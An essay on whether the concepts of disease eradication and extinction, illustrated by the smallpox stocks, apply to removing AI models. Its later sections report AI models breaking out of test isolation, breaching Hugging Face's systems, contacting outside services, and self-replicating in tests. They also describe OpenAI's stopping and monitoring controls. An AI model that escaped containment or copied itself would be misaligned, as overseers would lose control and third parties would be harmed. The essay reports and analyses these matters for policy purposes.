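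In August 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham, fell ill with smallpox. She worked above a laboratory that was studying the virus. She died on 11 September, the last person known to have died of the disease. Her mother caught it from her but recovered. A government inquiry concluded that the virus had travelled through a service duct, though nobody has proved the route. Natural transmission had ended ten months before Parker fell ill, leaving laboratories as the only known source of infection.

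By 1984 only two laboratories officially held the live virus, one at CDC in Atlanta and one in Moscow. Russia moved its collection in 1994 to Vector, a research centre in Koltsovo, near Novosibirsk. South Africa had destroyed its live virus but kept cloned fragments of the viral DNA. It destroyed the fragments in January 2014 in front of WHO staff and other witnesses, according to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019).

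### Three decades of postponement

The World Health Assembly has returned to the two remaining stocks many times since 1996.

| Year | What the Assembly did |
|---|---|
| 1996 | Set a date for destruction, 30 June 1999 |
| 1999 | Allowed the laboratories to keep the virus for research until 2002 at the latest |
| 2002 | Extended the permission without a new date |
| 2007 | Confirmed the extension and asked for a major review of the research in 2010 |
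| 2011 | Reaffirmed that the stocks should go, but put off the choice of a date |
| 2019 | Considered extending the research by up to five years |
| 2024 | Endorsed keeping the virus, with a review in 2029 or sooner |

The permissions of 1999 and 2002 required all approved research to aim at specific results and have a time limit, according to WHO's *根除天花* ("Smallpox eradication", 2024). In 2011 the United States argued that the world needed more vaccines and drugs before the remaining smallpox virus was destroyed. Twenty-seven countries backed it and seven backed the opposing side, led by Iran, as CPHI Online's *WHO Meeting Decides to Delay Smallpox Demolition* reports.

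Earlier Assemblies had agreed that the virus should be destroyed but disagreed about when. According to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*, the 2024 Assembly instead endorsed "continuing retention" on the advice of the committee that oversees the research. The item is still listed on WHO's agenda as "destruction of variola virus stocks".

In the meantime, WHO is supposed to send independent experts to inspect each site every two years. According to WHO's *Variola virus repository safety inspections*, they usually go when the laboratory has shut down for maintenance and staff have decontaminated it, so that they can enter areas that are otherwise hard to reach. But the dates in WHO's *Biosafety inspection reports* show that inspectors visited Koltsovo in early 2019 and didn't return until October 2023. In September 2019, a gas explosion during building work injured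 a worker there, although Russian officials said the room contained no dangerous pathogens.

The latest visits were to Koltsovo in November 2025 and to Atlanta from 27 April to 1 May 2026. WHO (2026) reports that the Atlanta laboratory met international standards and had no problems needing immediate correction, though the inspectors asked for a plan to fix lesser ones. The United States had completed its withdrawal from WHO on 22 January 2026, according to CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026). It still let the inspectors in, which is reassuring, but a country outside WHO could more easily refuse a future visit.

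### The case for destruction

Supporters of destruction worry most about accidents. People's Health Movement's *Smallpox eradication*, a commentary by a network of health activists, points out that inspectors keep finding things to improve at both sites. Even a small yearly risk adds up if the stocks stay indefinitely. If each of the two laboratories had a one-in-1,000 chance of an escape each year, the chance of at least one escape over 50 years would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or nearly 10%. Nobody knows the real figure, and it may be far lower, but it cannot be zero while people handle live virus.

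The usual reply is that health workers could contain an escape by vaccinating each patient's contacts, as they did in the original campaign. In 2019 WHO reported that stockpiles worldwide held an estimated 600–700 million doses of smallpox vaccine. But few people under 50 have ever had the vaccine, and the National Academies' *Future State of Smallpox Medical Countermeasures* (2024), a report commissioned by the US government, judges that manufacturers could not make enough vaccines and drugs for a large international outbreak.

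Theft is a second worry, since an insider with a grievance might get past guards who would stop anybody else. Supporters of retention reply that destroying two well-guarded collections would do little to stop a determined government, which has other ways to get the virus. That is a fair point about governments, but it applies less to an insider, who may have access to the freezer and no other way to get the virus.

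The moral argument for destroying the remaining stocks of variola is that it would finish what the eradication campaign started. Henderson wanted every country to destroy its stocks and then treat possession of the virus as a crime against humanity. Two governments still keep the virus, which makes it hard for them to tell others that nobody may have it. The proposal's weakness is that it assumes anyone found with the virus kept it on purpose, but in 2014 American officials found some that their own scientists had forgotten.

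### The case for retention

Those who want to keep the variola virus say that scientists need it to develop drugs, vaccines and tests. WHO's advisory committee considered these three uses separately in 2018. Most members thought that developing safer vaccines required no live virus beyond the studies already approved. They were divided about tests, and most thought that developing more drugs still required live virus.

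The need for drugs is the best of the three reasons to keep the smallpox virus. In July 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration approved tecovirimat, the first drug for smallpox. A virus can become resistant to a single drug, so the committee wanted a second that worked differently. By 2023 Russia had approved another drug, but it works in much the same way as tecovirimat. Doctors may avoid a third, brincidofovir, because of its side effects. Resistance to tecovirimat had appeared in a few mpox patients who needed long treatment.

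Yet tecovirimat is also good evidence for the other side. There are no smallpox patients to test a drug on, so the American regulator relied on safety trials in healthy people and studies of animals infected with related viruses. The National Academies reply that research with live variola is essential for developing better animal models and for fully checking that a drug works. Such research would give doctors more confidence in a drug, but regulators have shown that they will approve a drug without it.

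Manufacturers need variola even less for vaccines, since they make them from vaccinia, a milder relative. *6 forgotten smallpox samples have been found in a US lab* (Asher, 2026) mentions a 2010 review for WHO which concluded that the stocks served no essential public health purpose. WHO reports that in November 2024 the advisory committee recommended that laboratories keep any use of live virus for tests to a minimum.

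The debate shifted towards keeping the remaining smallpox virus stocks after mpox began spreading around the world in 2022. By late 2023 mpox had reached 116 countries, several of which used vaccines and drugs developed for smallpox. In WHO's *Provisional summary record of the eleventh meeting* (2024), a director recalls that before the outbreak the organisation had been under pressure to reduce or stop its work on this family of viruses.

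At the same meeting, Switzerland asked to discuss the variola stocks separately from mpox in future. It was right to do so, because although past smallpox research helped mpox patients, it doesn't follow that developing the next mpox drug will require live variola. Doctors can get mpox virus from their patients. The National Academies themselves suggest that research directly on the viruses now circulating could be more immediately useful, and could also help prepare for smallpox.

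Thailand still wants the stocks destroyed. Its representative added that, as long as they exist, the countries that insist on keeping them should pay for poorer countries to have the resulting vaccines and drugs at low cost. The American position is that destruction should wait until the world is well enough prepared for an outbreak and no longer needs the virus for research. Neither condition has a numerical threshold, and a better drug, or one that works differently from the last, can always be useful.

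People's Health Movement's *Statement on Agenda Item 10.2 (D)* complained that the number of approved projects was not falling towards zero, as it should be. The committee assessed ten projects in 2018 and 12 in 2023. There is a reasonable case for keeping the virus a few more years for a specific drug, but a much weaker one for keeping it with no stated end point, which is closer to the arrangement the laboratories have had since 2002.

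### The vials in Bethesda

In mid-2014, staff at the National Institutes of Health in Bethesda, Maryland, were preparing to move a Food and Drug Administration laboratory when they found old vials labelled "variola" in a storage room, as Worthy News' *Vials of smallpox virus found where they shouldn’t have been* describes. CDC found variola DNA in six of the 16 suspect vials, and all six still contained live virus, although they dated from the 1950s.

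The official list of two sites had been wrong for three decades, though nobody had lied about it. The missing site was in one of the two countries that managed the list. CDC sequenced the virus, found three known strains and one new to science, and destroyed the vials in front of WHO witnesses.

A label can also name a pathogen that isn't in the vial. In 2021 a laboratory worker in Pennsylvania found frozen vials marked "smallpox", but they held only vaccinia.

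Verifying that no specimens exist is much harder than verifying that nobody is infected. An undetected infection either dies out or spreads until somebody notices, so each year without cases makes a hidden infection less likely. A freeze-dried sample neither dies out nor spreads. The Bethesda vials were no easier to find in 2013 than in 1963, so decades without a discovery were not evidence that they didn't exist.

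Even a search of most of the world's freezers can easily miss a vial. Suppose ten forgotten vials lie in ten different freezers, and inspectors search 90% of the world's freezers without overlooking a vial in any of them. Their chance of finding all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If they search 99% of the freezers, it rises to about 90%. But inspectors who had found nine vials could not know whether there was a tenth.

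A government may also hide the virus deliberately. Michael Osterholm, director of an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, told CIDRAP News (*National Academies report says US not ready for intentional, accidental smallpox outbreak*) that other countries could well have it, "particularly in North Korea". He gave no evidence for this belief, but no inspection programme could prove him wrong, and WHO's inspectors visit only the two laboratories that admit to having the virus.

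The definition also covers nature, which for smallpox mainly means old graves. In 2026 researchers reported variola DNA in two naturally mummified bodies from northern Chile, dated to between about 1492 and 1631. Gavi's *Can an ancient virus be brought back to life?* (2026) explains that they found no intact virus, only damaged fragments that cannot infect anyone. The definition is probably easier to satisfy in nature than in laboratories.

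An Assembly could therefore certify that the two official stocks were gone and that every country had searched and declared that it had no others, but it could not certify extinction the way commissions certify eradication.

### Rinderpest and poliovirus stocks

Countries have handled rinderpest in a more orderly way. When they declared it eradicated in 2011, they also agreed to destroy their samples of the virus or move them to a few approved laboratories. Researchers then asked 150 countries what they still had, and found 44 laboratories in 35 countries with field strains, weakened vaccine strains or diagnostic samples. Some of the laboratories were still doing experiments or making vaccine.

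The Pirbright Institute in England, which had one of the largest collections of rinderpest virus, sequenced the strains' genomes and then destroyed the samples in 2019. Sequencing first preserves most of what a researcher might later want to know, such as how the strains were related, so it removes one of the most common reasons for keeping the virus. CDC also sequenced the smallpox virus (variola) in the Bethesda vials before destroying them. WHO's advisory committee has recommended that the laboratories in Atlanta and Koltsovo finish sequencing their remaining variola samples and publish the results, and both have agreed.

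Rinderpest is still not extinct, because the approved laboratories keep some virus, partly so they could make vaccine if it came back. But governments have had less reason to quarrel over it than over variola, because it doesn't infect people and no country has built its defence planning around it.

Poliovirus is harder to deal with than either, because many laboratories may have it without knowing. After WHO announced in 2015 that wild type 2 had been eradicated, it asked every country to destroy its type 2 samples or keep them in a small number of secure facilities. But a freezer of stool samples collected years ago to study diarrhoea could easily contain poliovirus if polio was circulating nearby at the time. The laboratory's records would not mention polio, so searching them would not find it.

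Some manufacturers also grow wild poliovirus in large quantities to make the injected vaccine. In April 2017 a spill at a Dutch vaccine plant infected a worker with wild type 2. He had been vaccinated, stayed isolated at home and infected nobody else. As long as the world needs this vaccine, the factories that make it could release the virus. Manufacturers are turning to weakened strains, which would make an escape less dangerous, but they would still be growing poliovirus.

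### When the genome is public

In 2002 scientists in New York State announced that they had made infectious poliovirus from its published genome. In January 2018 another team reported making horsepox virus, a relative of variola, from synthetic DNA. Neither team needed a natural specimen of the virus. Scientists published complete variola genomes in the early 1990s.

A group advising WHO concluded in 2015 that the risk of smallpox returning had increased. The National Academies consider it possible to make infectious variola from published genomes, and conclude that even the guaranteed destruction of every existing collection would not rule out smallpox's return.

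Destroying the two official stocks would still remove some dangers.

| Danger | Would destroying the official stocks remove it? |
|---|---|
| An accident in Atlanta or Koltsovo | Yes |
| Theft from either laboratory | Yes |
| A forgotten vial somewhere else | No |
| A stock that a government is hiding | No |
| Somebody rebuilding the virus from its genome | No |

People often use the argument from information as a reason not to bother with destruction. It is a good answer to the claim that destruction would end the threat of smallpox, but it does not refute the first two rows of the table. A stored virus can escape by accident, for example through a service duct, whereas rebuilding one from a genome on a computer takes skill and intent.

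The argument also weakens the case for keeping the virus. If scientists can rebuild variola, its destruction can be reversed, and a future Assembly could allow a secure laboratory to recreate it in an emergency. WHO's rules currently ban attempts to produce live variola from DNA and bar laboratories other than the two official ones from holding DNA amounting to more than 20% of the genome. These rules are recommendations, and bind a laboratory only where its government has written them into law.

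Sequencing a virus before destroying it makes researchers more willing to give up their samples, but it also adds to the information from which someone could recreate the virus. For variola the extra risk is probably small, since complete genomes have been public for decades. For an unsequenced pathogen, publishing the genome before destroying the samples would create a danger that destruction alone would not. Russia's representative told WHO in January 2024 that governments must prevent the illegal use of published variola genomes, though Koltsovo had just agreed to help publish more of them.

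### No specimens, or no recipe either?

Dowdle defines extinction as the point when the pathogen "no longer exists in nature or in the laboratory". A sequence in a database describes a virus but cannot infect anyone, so the plain reading is that extinction means no specimens remain. The variola genome was already public when the Dahlem participants met, but they didn't mention it and had little reason to, five years before the poliovirus announcement.

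The case for a stricter definition of extinction, which requires that neither specimens nor instructions for making the pathogen remain, rests on what people want extinction to achieve. In the island example, destroying the last samples of grey fever removed the islanders' one remaining danger only if nobody had published the virus's genome. If someone had, the islanders would be wise to keep some vaccine, as WHO does for smallpox. WHO has about 2.7 million doses in Switzerland, and four countries have pledged some 28 million more. It would not be safe to throw those doses away even if the variola stocks were destroyed.

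But under the stricter reading, variola can never become extinct, because its genome is in journals, databases and private computers around the world, and nobody could find and delete every copy. A pathogen could even stop being extinct without anyone making it. The Chilean bodies contained a lineage of variola that had died out centuries ago, and it had neither specimens nor a recipe until researchers pieced its genome together. It would be odd to say that the lineage stopped being extinct because its genome had been recorded.

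The term "extinction" is best kept for the absence of specimens, with a separate statement of whether anyone could rebuild the pathogen. Eliminating specimens means searching freezers, while preventing reconstruction means regulating who may make long pieces of DNA. The distinction largely disappears for an AI model because its weights are a file, so a stored copy is also the information needed to recreate it.

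If extinction refers only to specimens, it is a smaller achievement than it seemed in 1997. It ends the risk of accidents, but unlike eradication, it doesn't by itself make any precaution unnecessary except guarding the freezers.

### Guinea worm, where the two goals may coincide

Some parasites may go extinct as soon as they are eradicated. A laboratory can store a virus in a freezer, but Guinea worm has to keep moving between water fleas and a person or animal. Its larvae die in water within weeks unless a flea eats them, and the fleas don't live long. If nobody keeps the worm alive in a laboratory, the species will go extinct soon after the last infection ends.

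The evidence for eradication would then also be evidence for extinction. After the three years without an infection that certifiers require, a living worm could be in very few places. Inspectors wouldn't need to search the world's freezers. Dead worms in museum jars don't matter, since they can't infect anything.

The argument from information doesn't yet apply either, because nobody can build a Guinea worm from its published genome. The worm could therefore become extinct even by the stricter reading, whereas variola cannot.

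Whether eradicating Guinea worm would also make it extinct depends on what laboratories do as well as on biology. Scientists have infected dogs with the worm in experiments, and a laboratory that kept passing it from animal to animal would prevent its extinction. It would arguably prevent eradication too, since each of those animals would be a new infection. Freezing could allow eradication without extinction. The worm that causes river blindness matures only in people and a few other apes, yet researchers can freeze its larvae and revive them. If someone learns to do this with Guinea worm and stores a few larvae before the last infected dog recovers, the campaign will end with frozen stocks to guard, as the smallpox campaign did.

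## What the definitions would refer to when the target is an AI model

The 1997 definitions refer to a pathogen, the infections it causes, the disease that may follow and an area. Copies of an AI model can also multiply and move from place to place, so all five goals might apply to them, but anyone using these goals first has to specify what counts as the pathogen, the infection, the disease and the area.

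### Weights, running instances and AI agents

A language model, the kind of AI model behind chatbots, consists mainly of numbers called weights. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model is good at predicting text. After that, they stay fixed unless somebody trains the model further. Qwen3.6-27B, which the Chinese company Alibaba has released to the public, has about 27 billion weights. At two bytes each, they make a file of about 54 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick.

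The file of weights does nothing until someone loads it into a computer's memory. The computer then combines the weights with a user's text to work out a reply. Each such execution is a running instance. Any number of computers can run instances from copies of the same file, and stopping an instance doesn't change the file.

An AI agent is a running instance with tools, memory and instructions that let it pursue a task, such as repairing software. Its memory is usually text stored separately from the weights, so two agents can have identical weights but different tasks and different records of what they have done. If the owner pauses an agent, nothing is running, but anyone with the weights and the saved memory can resume it.

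### Counterparts for the public-health terms

| Public-health term | Proposed counterpart | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pathogen | A model, meaning a particular set of weights | Qwen3.6-27B |
| Specimen in a freezer | A stored copy of the weights | A file on a backup disk |
| Infection | A running instance | A server that is answering questions with the model |
| Disease | Harm that instances do | Fraud, or a break-in to a company's network |
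| Area | A country, a cloud provider or a platform | All the computers that one company rents out |

Running instances correspond fairly closely to infections. Incidence is the number of instances that start in a given period, and prevalence is the number running at one time. If nobody starts a new instance, incidence is zero, but an old one may run for months more, like a lifelong infection in someone who caught it years ago. Most instances do no harm, as most people infected with polio are never paralysed.

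Instances are harder to count than patients. One computer can hold a single copy of the weights in memory and use it for 50 conversations at once, so 1,000 such computers could count as 1,000 instances or as 50,000. A regulator who wants to halve the number of instances has to say which count to use. The choice doesn't matter if the goal is zero loaded copies, because there can be no conversations without one.

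Harm is a looser match for disease. Dowdle's definition requires "a specified disease". One model can help with fraud, break-ins and much else, so a government would have to specify the harm it wants to end. Other models and unaided people can do the same harm, so AI-assisted fraud is more like diarrhoea, which has many causes, than smallpox, which has only one.

Harm can also happen far from the instance that causes it. Suppose a criminal runs a model on a server in Ireland and uses it to cheat pensioners in Canada. This is an infection in Ireland that causes disease in Canada. Canada could remove every instance in its territory and still have as many victims. With a pathogen, an area that has no new infections soon has no new illness, but with an AI model, eliminating the infection from an area doesn't eliminate the disease there.

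The area can be hard to define. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, point out that a single conversation may use chips in several data centres on different continents. A country can still serve as an area if an instance is counted wherever its chips are, but some instances would then be in more than one country at once.

A cloud provider, which rents out computers, may be a better area for elimination than a country, even though Dowdle's wording specifies a geographical area. The area needs a clear boundary and an outside from which the threat could return. A provider knows which computers it owns, and its customers can upload a model from elsewhere. A platform, such as a website that hosts models for others to download or run, also meets both requirements.

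### Which copies count as the same model?

An exact copy has the same weights as the original. Engineers can check this by comparing the files' hashes, which are short codes computed from their contents. Two files with the same hash are almost certainly identical. But changing one weight out of 27 billion changes the hash and has practically no effect on what the model can do. Different hashes therefore don't show that two models differ in any way that matters.

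People who share models often alter them much more than that. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, mapped the family trees of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public website for sharing them. One family, descended from IBM's language model Granite 3.1, had 147 members over five generations. Thirteen of the original's 18 direct offspring were compressed copies, and the other five were fine-tuned.

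A compressed copy stores each weight less precisely. Using 4 bits per weight instead of 16 would shrink the Qwen file from 54 gigabytes to about 13.5. Such compression usually reduces accuracy only slightly. If only exact copies counted, IBM's model could count as gone while 13 near-duplicates remained available.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new examples. It can turn a general model into a medical one, or undo the training that made it refuse dangerous requests. Some developers publish only an adapter, a small file of adjustments that works only with the original weights. Others merge models by averaging their weights, so the result has more than one parent. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) lists 143 models in the family of Qwen 2.5-7B, another Alibaba model, and sorts them into fine-tuned, merged and other. If a government wants to remove only one of a merged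 model's parents, it has to decide which family the merged model belongs to.

A developer can also train a new model on an old one's answers. The new model may imitate the old one closely, but it has its own weights, and its developer never needs the original file.

Polio specialists face a similar choice about whether to count vaccine-derived strains as type 2 virus. The smallpox campaign avoided this choice by targeting both the severe and mild forms of the disease.

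A workable rule for AI models would have three parts:

- Exact and compressed copies always count.
- Fine-tuned and merged descendants count if they can still do whatever made people want the original gone.
- A model trained only on the original's answers is a new model.

The second part would require a lot of testing, and testers can miss an ability. But descent alone is a poor guide. Laufer and colleagues found that two models fine-tuned from the same parent resemble each other more, on average, than either resembles the parent. This suggests that developers tend to change models quickly and in similar directions. The study compared published descriptions, such as licences, languages and intended tasks, so it doesn't show how similar the models' weights or abilities are.

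The third part leaves a gap, because a good imitation could do the same harm as the original. Closing the gap by counting every imitation would be worse, because many developers train partly on text that other models wrote, and the rule could cover much of the industry.

Any rule that includes descendants also needs a way to find them. The Hugging Face trees rely on what uploaders declare, and a third of the models there have no descriptive page at all. Researchers are working on ways to infer a model's parents from the model itself, with mixed results:

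- *Fingerprints Run in the Family* (2026) compared the outputs of 18 image generators whose ancestry was known. The measured distances between models had a correlation of 0.46 with their distances on the true family tree, where 1 would be perfect agreement.
- *A Model Zoo of Vision Transformers* (2025) tested a method that had worked very well on models built for the purpose, and found that it broke down when the descendants differed only slightly.
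- *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) assumes that researchers have every model in the tree, which nobody searching for hidden copies could assume.

### Whether copies are one AI agent or many

*How to Count AIs* begins with an imaginary assistant that launches 17 copies of itself to speed up a home internet connection. Three months later, two FBI agents visit the home because AI systems working on the problem have been using a defence contractor's network. Arbel and colleagues ask whether the assistant and its copies are one AI agent or 18.

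One proposal, illustrated with identical twins named Anna and Betty, is that the law should group AI systems by their goals. If Betty doesn't care what happens to Anna, punishing Anna for Betty's crimes won't deter Betty, so the law must treat them as two people. If each is content when either gets what she wants, the law has to treat them as one and punish both. In the same way, 18 copies of a model would count as one agent if they shared a goal and as 18 if each had its own.

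That may be a sensible way to assign blame, but a programme to remove a model doesn't need it. Public-health programmes count pathogens and infections, which have no goals. An instance is gone when it has stopped, so if 17 of the 18 copies have stopped, the programme still has one to find, whether the copies are one agent or many.

The distinction between a model and an agent matters because either can outlast the other. Arbel and colleagues compare an AI agent to the ship of Theseus, whose owners replaced its planks one by one until none of the originals was left. If an agent's owner switched it to newer weights but kept its memory and instructions, removing the old model would not stop the agent. Deleting the agent's memory would leave the old model available to anyone with a copy. The five goals fit a model better than an agent, because people can at least compare two sets of weights,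 while Arbel and colleagues admit that it is hard to tell from an AI system's behaviour what its own goals are.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Unlike an infection, a stored file of model weights doesn't need new hosts to survive. In this respect it is like freeze-dried virus. Disks fail after some years, but anyone who copies the file to a new disk before the old one fails has a perfect replacement.

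Investigators trace chains of measles transmission using genetic differences between samples of the virus. Exact copies of a model have no such differences, so someone who finds a copy on a laptop cannot tell from the weights who passed it on or how many other copies were made. Fine-tuned descendants are easier to trace because their weights have changed.

People can also start any number of instances from a single file. Suppose health workers reduce an infection from 10,000 new cases per generation to one. If each case then led to two more and a generation took two weeks, the infection would need about six months to return to its old level. If a company stops 9,999 of its 10,000 instances, it can restart them all the same afternoon, provided it still has the computers. The number of instances depends on how many computers people have and want to use, and very little on how many instances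 were running before.

The reproduction number has no meaning for most AI models. One measles case causes another, but an instance of a chatbot doesn't normally start further instances. People start them from stored files. Instances are like cases of neonatal tetanus, which don't cause one another either, so stopping one instance does nothing to prevent the next.

The last difference is that people want AI models. Almost nobody tries to catch measles, and patients usually cooperate with the people treating them. A model's users may pay for it, depend on it at work and keep a spare copy in case someone tries to take it away. They can also restart it years later. The closest parallel in public health is smallpox virus, which two governments keep because they think it is useful, but a popular model could have millions of owners.

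Dowdle's phrase "as a result of deliberate efforts" is also hard to apply to AI models, because users often abandon a model when a better one appears. If an old model has gone unused for a year because users switched to a newer one, its incidence is zero, but it doesn't count as eliminated under the 1997 wording.

### Three test cases

How well the public-health goals apply to an AI model depends largely on who has its weights and how new instances start. Three cases cover most situations.

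The weights of a laboratory-held model exist only on machines its developer can list. They resemble the official smallpox stocks, and here too the list may be incomplete, because an employee could have made a copy and forgotten it. A laboratory-held model can also cause harm outside the laboratory. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the main driver of the intrusion was a research model that OpenAI used only internally.

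Anyone can download the weights of an openly released model, such as Qwen3.6-27B or IBM's Granite. The developer can stop offering the file, but it has no list of the copies other people have saved, and some of them may have published compressed or fine-tuned versions.

A self-copying model runs outside its developer's machines and sets up further copies of itself. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines self-replication as a model putting a complete working replica of itself on other machines without human supervision. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which some openly released models copied themselves from machine to machine, and some of the copies made further copies. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou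 and Freeman, 2026) reports that stronger models could complete the whole process in simplified tests at Anthropic, and that smaller ones may be only months behind.

There is much less evidence of self-copying outside tests. A security expert quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* said in May 2026 that nobody had done this "in the wild, as far as I know" with language models running on local machines. Anthropic's October warning was also about what might soon become possible. The third case is therefore still hypothetical, but the tests make it realistic enough to plan for.

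A self-copying model is the only one of the three with a true reproduction number, because each instance can lead to others. Zhou and Freeman expect that the number of copies might take days to double, which they consider slow. But if it doubled every three days and the model didn't run out of suitable machines, one copy would become about 1,000 in a month. Measles would spread at roughly that pace if each case infected 18 others. Securing computers against intrusion would work like vaccination, by reducing the number of places the model could spread to, but it wouldn't stop an owner who chose to run the model.

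The three cases can overlap. A laboratory-held model becomes an openly released one if a thief publishes its weights, and an openly released model could start copying itself. One model can also spread another. Air and colleagues tested some models that had no access to their own weights, and these models installed an openly released model instead. This would increase the number of copies of the openly released model, even though it had done none of the copying.

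### Three questions to ask of every goal

A goal for a disease or for a model raises three separate questions:

1. Is it well defined?
2. Could anyone reach it?
3. Could anyone know that they had reached it?

A goal is well defined only if two inspectors who knew everything about every computer in the world, including its files and what it was running, would have to agree on whether a programme had met the goal. "Remove Granite from Canada" fails this test because the inspectors might disagree about whether to count compressed copies, or an instance in Ireland that a Canadian was using. The government could fix the goal by stating which versions count and whether an instance is located where it runs or where its user is.

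The second question, whether the goal can be achieved, depends on tools, money and cooperation, all of which can change. Dowdle notes that a disease that seems impossible to eradicate now may become eradicable later, either because researchers develop better tools or because the obstacles turn out to be smaller in practice than in theory. Pursuing a goal that can't currently be achieved may waste money, but the goal still has a clear meaning, and people can say what would have to change to make it achievable.

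The third question is about evidence. What is true may differ from what anyone can confirm, as with the forgotten smallpox vials in Bethesda. If the last copy of a model's weights disappeared, the programme would have reached its goal even if nobody could confirm it. Poor evidence doesn't make a goal meaningless, but it can make it harder to reach, because a programme has to find infections to end them. Dowdle lists practical diagnostic tools among the three main conditions for eradication.

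A goal can be incoherent only if it fails on the first question, because then no outcome would clearly count as success. Sometimes a more exact definition fixes this, as with Granite in Canada. In other cases the goal contradicts itself. Under the 1997 wording, a ministry that promised to eradicate a model from one country would be promising a worldwide result within its own borders, which no amount of money or inspection could achieve.

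## Controlling AI copies, and eliminating them from one country or network

Control and both kinds of elimination apply to a limited area, so a government or company can attempt them without finding every copy of a model in the world. For an AI model, control would mean holding unauthorised copies, or the harm they do, at an agreed level. The equivalent of eliminating a disease would be ending a specified harm in the area, and the equivalent of eliminating infection would be having no running copies there. All three need continuing measures, because the weights still exist somewhere and anyone who has them can start another copy.

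### What level would be acceptable, and who would set it

A limit on unauthorised copies suits a model whose developer decides who may run it. The developer can count any instance outside its list of approved jobs as unauthorised and set the limit at or near zero. The same limit means little for an openly released model, because its licence usually lets anyone run it, so the limit has to be on harm instead. For example, a banking regulator might accept at most 200 thefts a year in which criminals used an AI agent. The regulator would seldom learn which model the thieves had used, so in practice it would need one limit for all models.

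Like governments and developers, websites that host models can set such limits. In May 2025 Civitai, a website for sharing image-generating models, banned models that imitate real people, after users had made sexual images of people with them without consent. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the site cited pressure from payment processors and new rules in the United States and Europe. A website may apply its limits unevenly. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi But Not of Biden* found that Hugging Face had removed models imitating Xi Jinping but kept very similar ones of Joe Biden.

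Legal thresholds for AI harm have a different purpose. According to the vendor Rework, OpenAI's governance framework sets the threshold for systemic risk at fifty deaths or $1 billion in property damage. This threshold marks where a risk becomes serious enough for special treatment, and nobody has agreed to tolerate harm below it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also warns that the company's older safety framework may define catastrophic risk differently, so one developer can have two thresholds.

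Whatever the level, somebody has to keep looking for copies, stopping the unauthorised ones and recording the harm. This costs money every year, as malaria control does. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* gives an idea of how large the cost might be for one company.

### A developer stopping its own jobs

Control is easiest when the developer owns every machine that runs the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes how the company contains its models during research, tests them before staff use them, and protects against misuse after release. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central stopping system the company has built, which connects every research job in which a model produces output and halts the output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If the system fails, the models' output also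 stops.

The 35 seconds begin when somebody decides to stop the job, which may be long after the trouble starts. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the November document, describes an incident on 20 September. An AI agent in training found a gap in its network isolation and sent a question to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but staff took about two and a half hours to stop the job. A faster switch shortens only the last step, after the company has noticed the problem and decided what to do about it.

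OpenAI's continuing measures, according to 日本時事新聞, include monitoring all output from its most advanced models during research and having teams of its strongest models try to break through the isolation, so that engineers can find the gaps first. The switch also protects people far from the data centre, because an agent attacking a company abroad stops when its instance stops. It leaves the stored weights intact, so OpenAI can start the job again, and it doesn't affect a copy running on someone else's computer.

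### Ending the harm while the copies remain

A government that cannot remove a model may still protect people and systems from it. When OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment in July 2026, they passed messages to one another and reached the internet through an internal service for distributing software packages. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced accounts' permanent permissions. Changes like these work against any model that tries the same route, including one nobody knows about.

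This resembles protecting newborn babies from tetanus while the bacteria stay in the soil, except that an AI agent can search for unprotected targets. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 hospitals in a country use software with the same flaw, and that criminals have an agent that can easily find vulnerable hospitals and break into 50 a month. Fixing the flaw in 950 hospitals would still leave the agent enough targets to break into 50 a month, so the number of victims would fall only as the last 50 hospitals were fixed, reaching zero when all of them were.

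Such a programme therefore has to provide almost complete protection before it shows results, and it has to name the harm precisely. A country could reach and check a goal of no break-ins through a specific flaw, but a goal of no break-ins by AI agents isn't realistic, because agents and people keep finding new flaws.

Elimination of disease is the only form of elimination available when the copies are out of reach, because anyone may have the weights or because the instances run in a country that won't cooperate. It is possible only if someone can protect the target. A hospital can repair its software, but an actress can't do anything to her face that would stop a model from imitating it. The remaining options for that harm are to act against the people who make the images or to remove the models.

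### Fifty thousand deletions and five thousand re-uploads

After banning AI models of real people, Civitai deleted at least 50,000 of them, according to a study by two University of Zurich researchers, which 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes. Volunteers organising on Discord, a chat service, had already been saving the files. They sped up when Civitai announced the ban, which gave the original uploaders "a short period of time" before deletion. The volunteers then put more than 5,000 of the models on Hugging Face, some of them using a program that uploaded Civitai models in batches.

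About one deleted model in ten had therefore reappeared on a single other site. The share may have grown later, since the volunteers were still uploading when the reporter counted, and it excludes files that people kept on their own disks. But the count doesn't measure how many people used the re-uploaded models, which were hard to find because their pages had names such as "Test model". To find the copy of an old Civitai model, users needed a separate website that the volunteers had built.

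Civitai deleted files, which correspond to specimens rather than infections, so this isn't a pure case of eliminating infection. But most new instances come from public files, and a site that offers none has at least stopped supplying them. Hugging Face's content policy, by contrast, didn't explicitly forbid models of real people, although Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* points out that its executives had called in *Teen Vogue* for an end to deepfake pornography made without consent. Elimination from Civitai led to importation into Hugging Face, and the advance notice helped.

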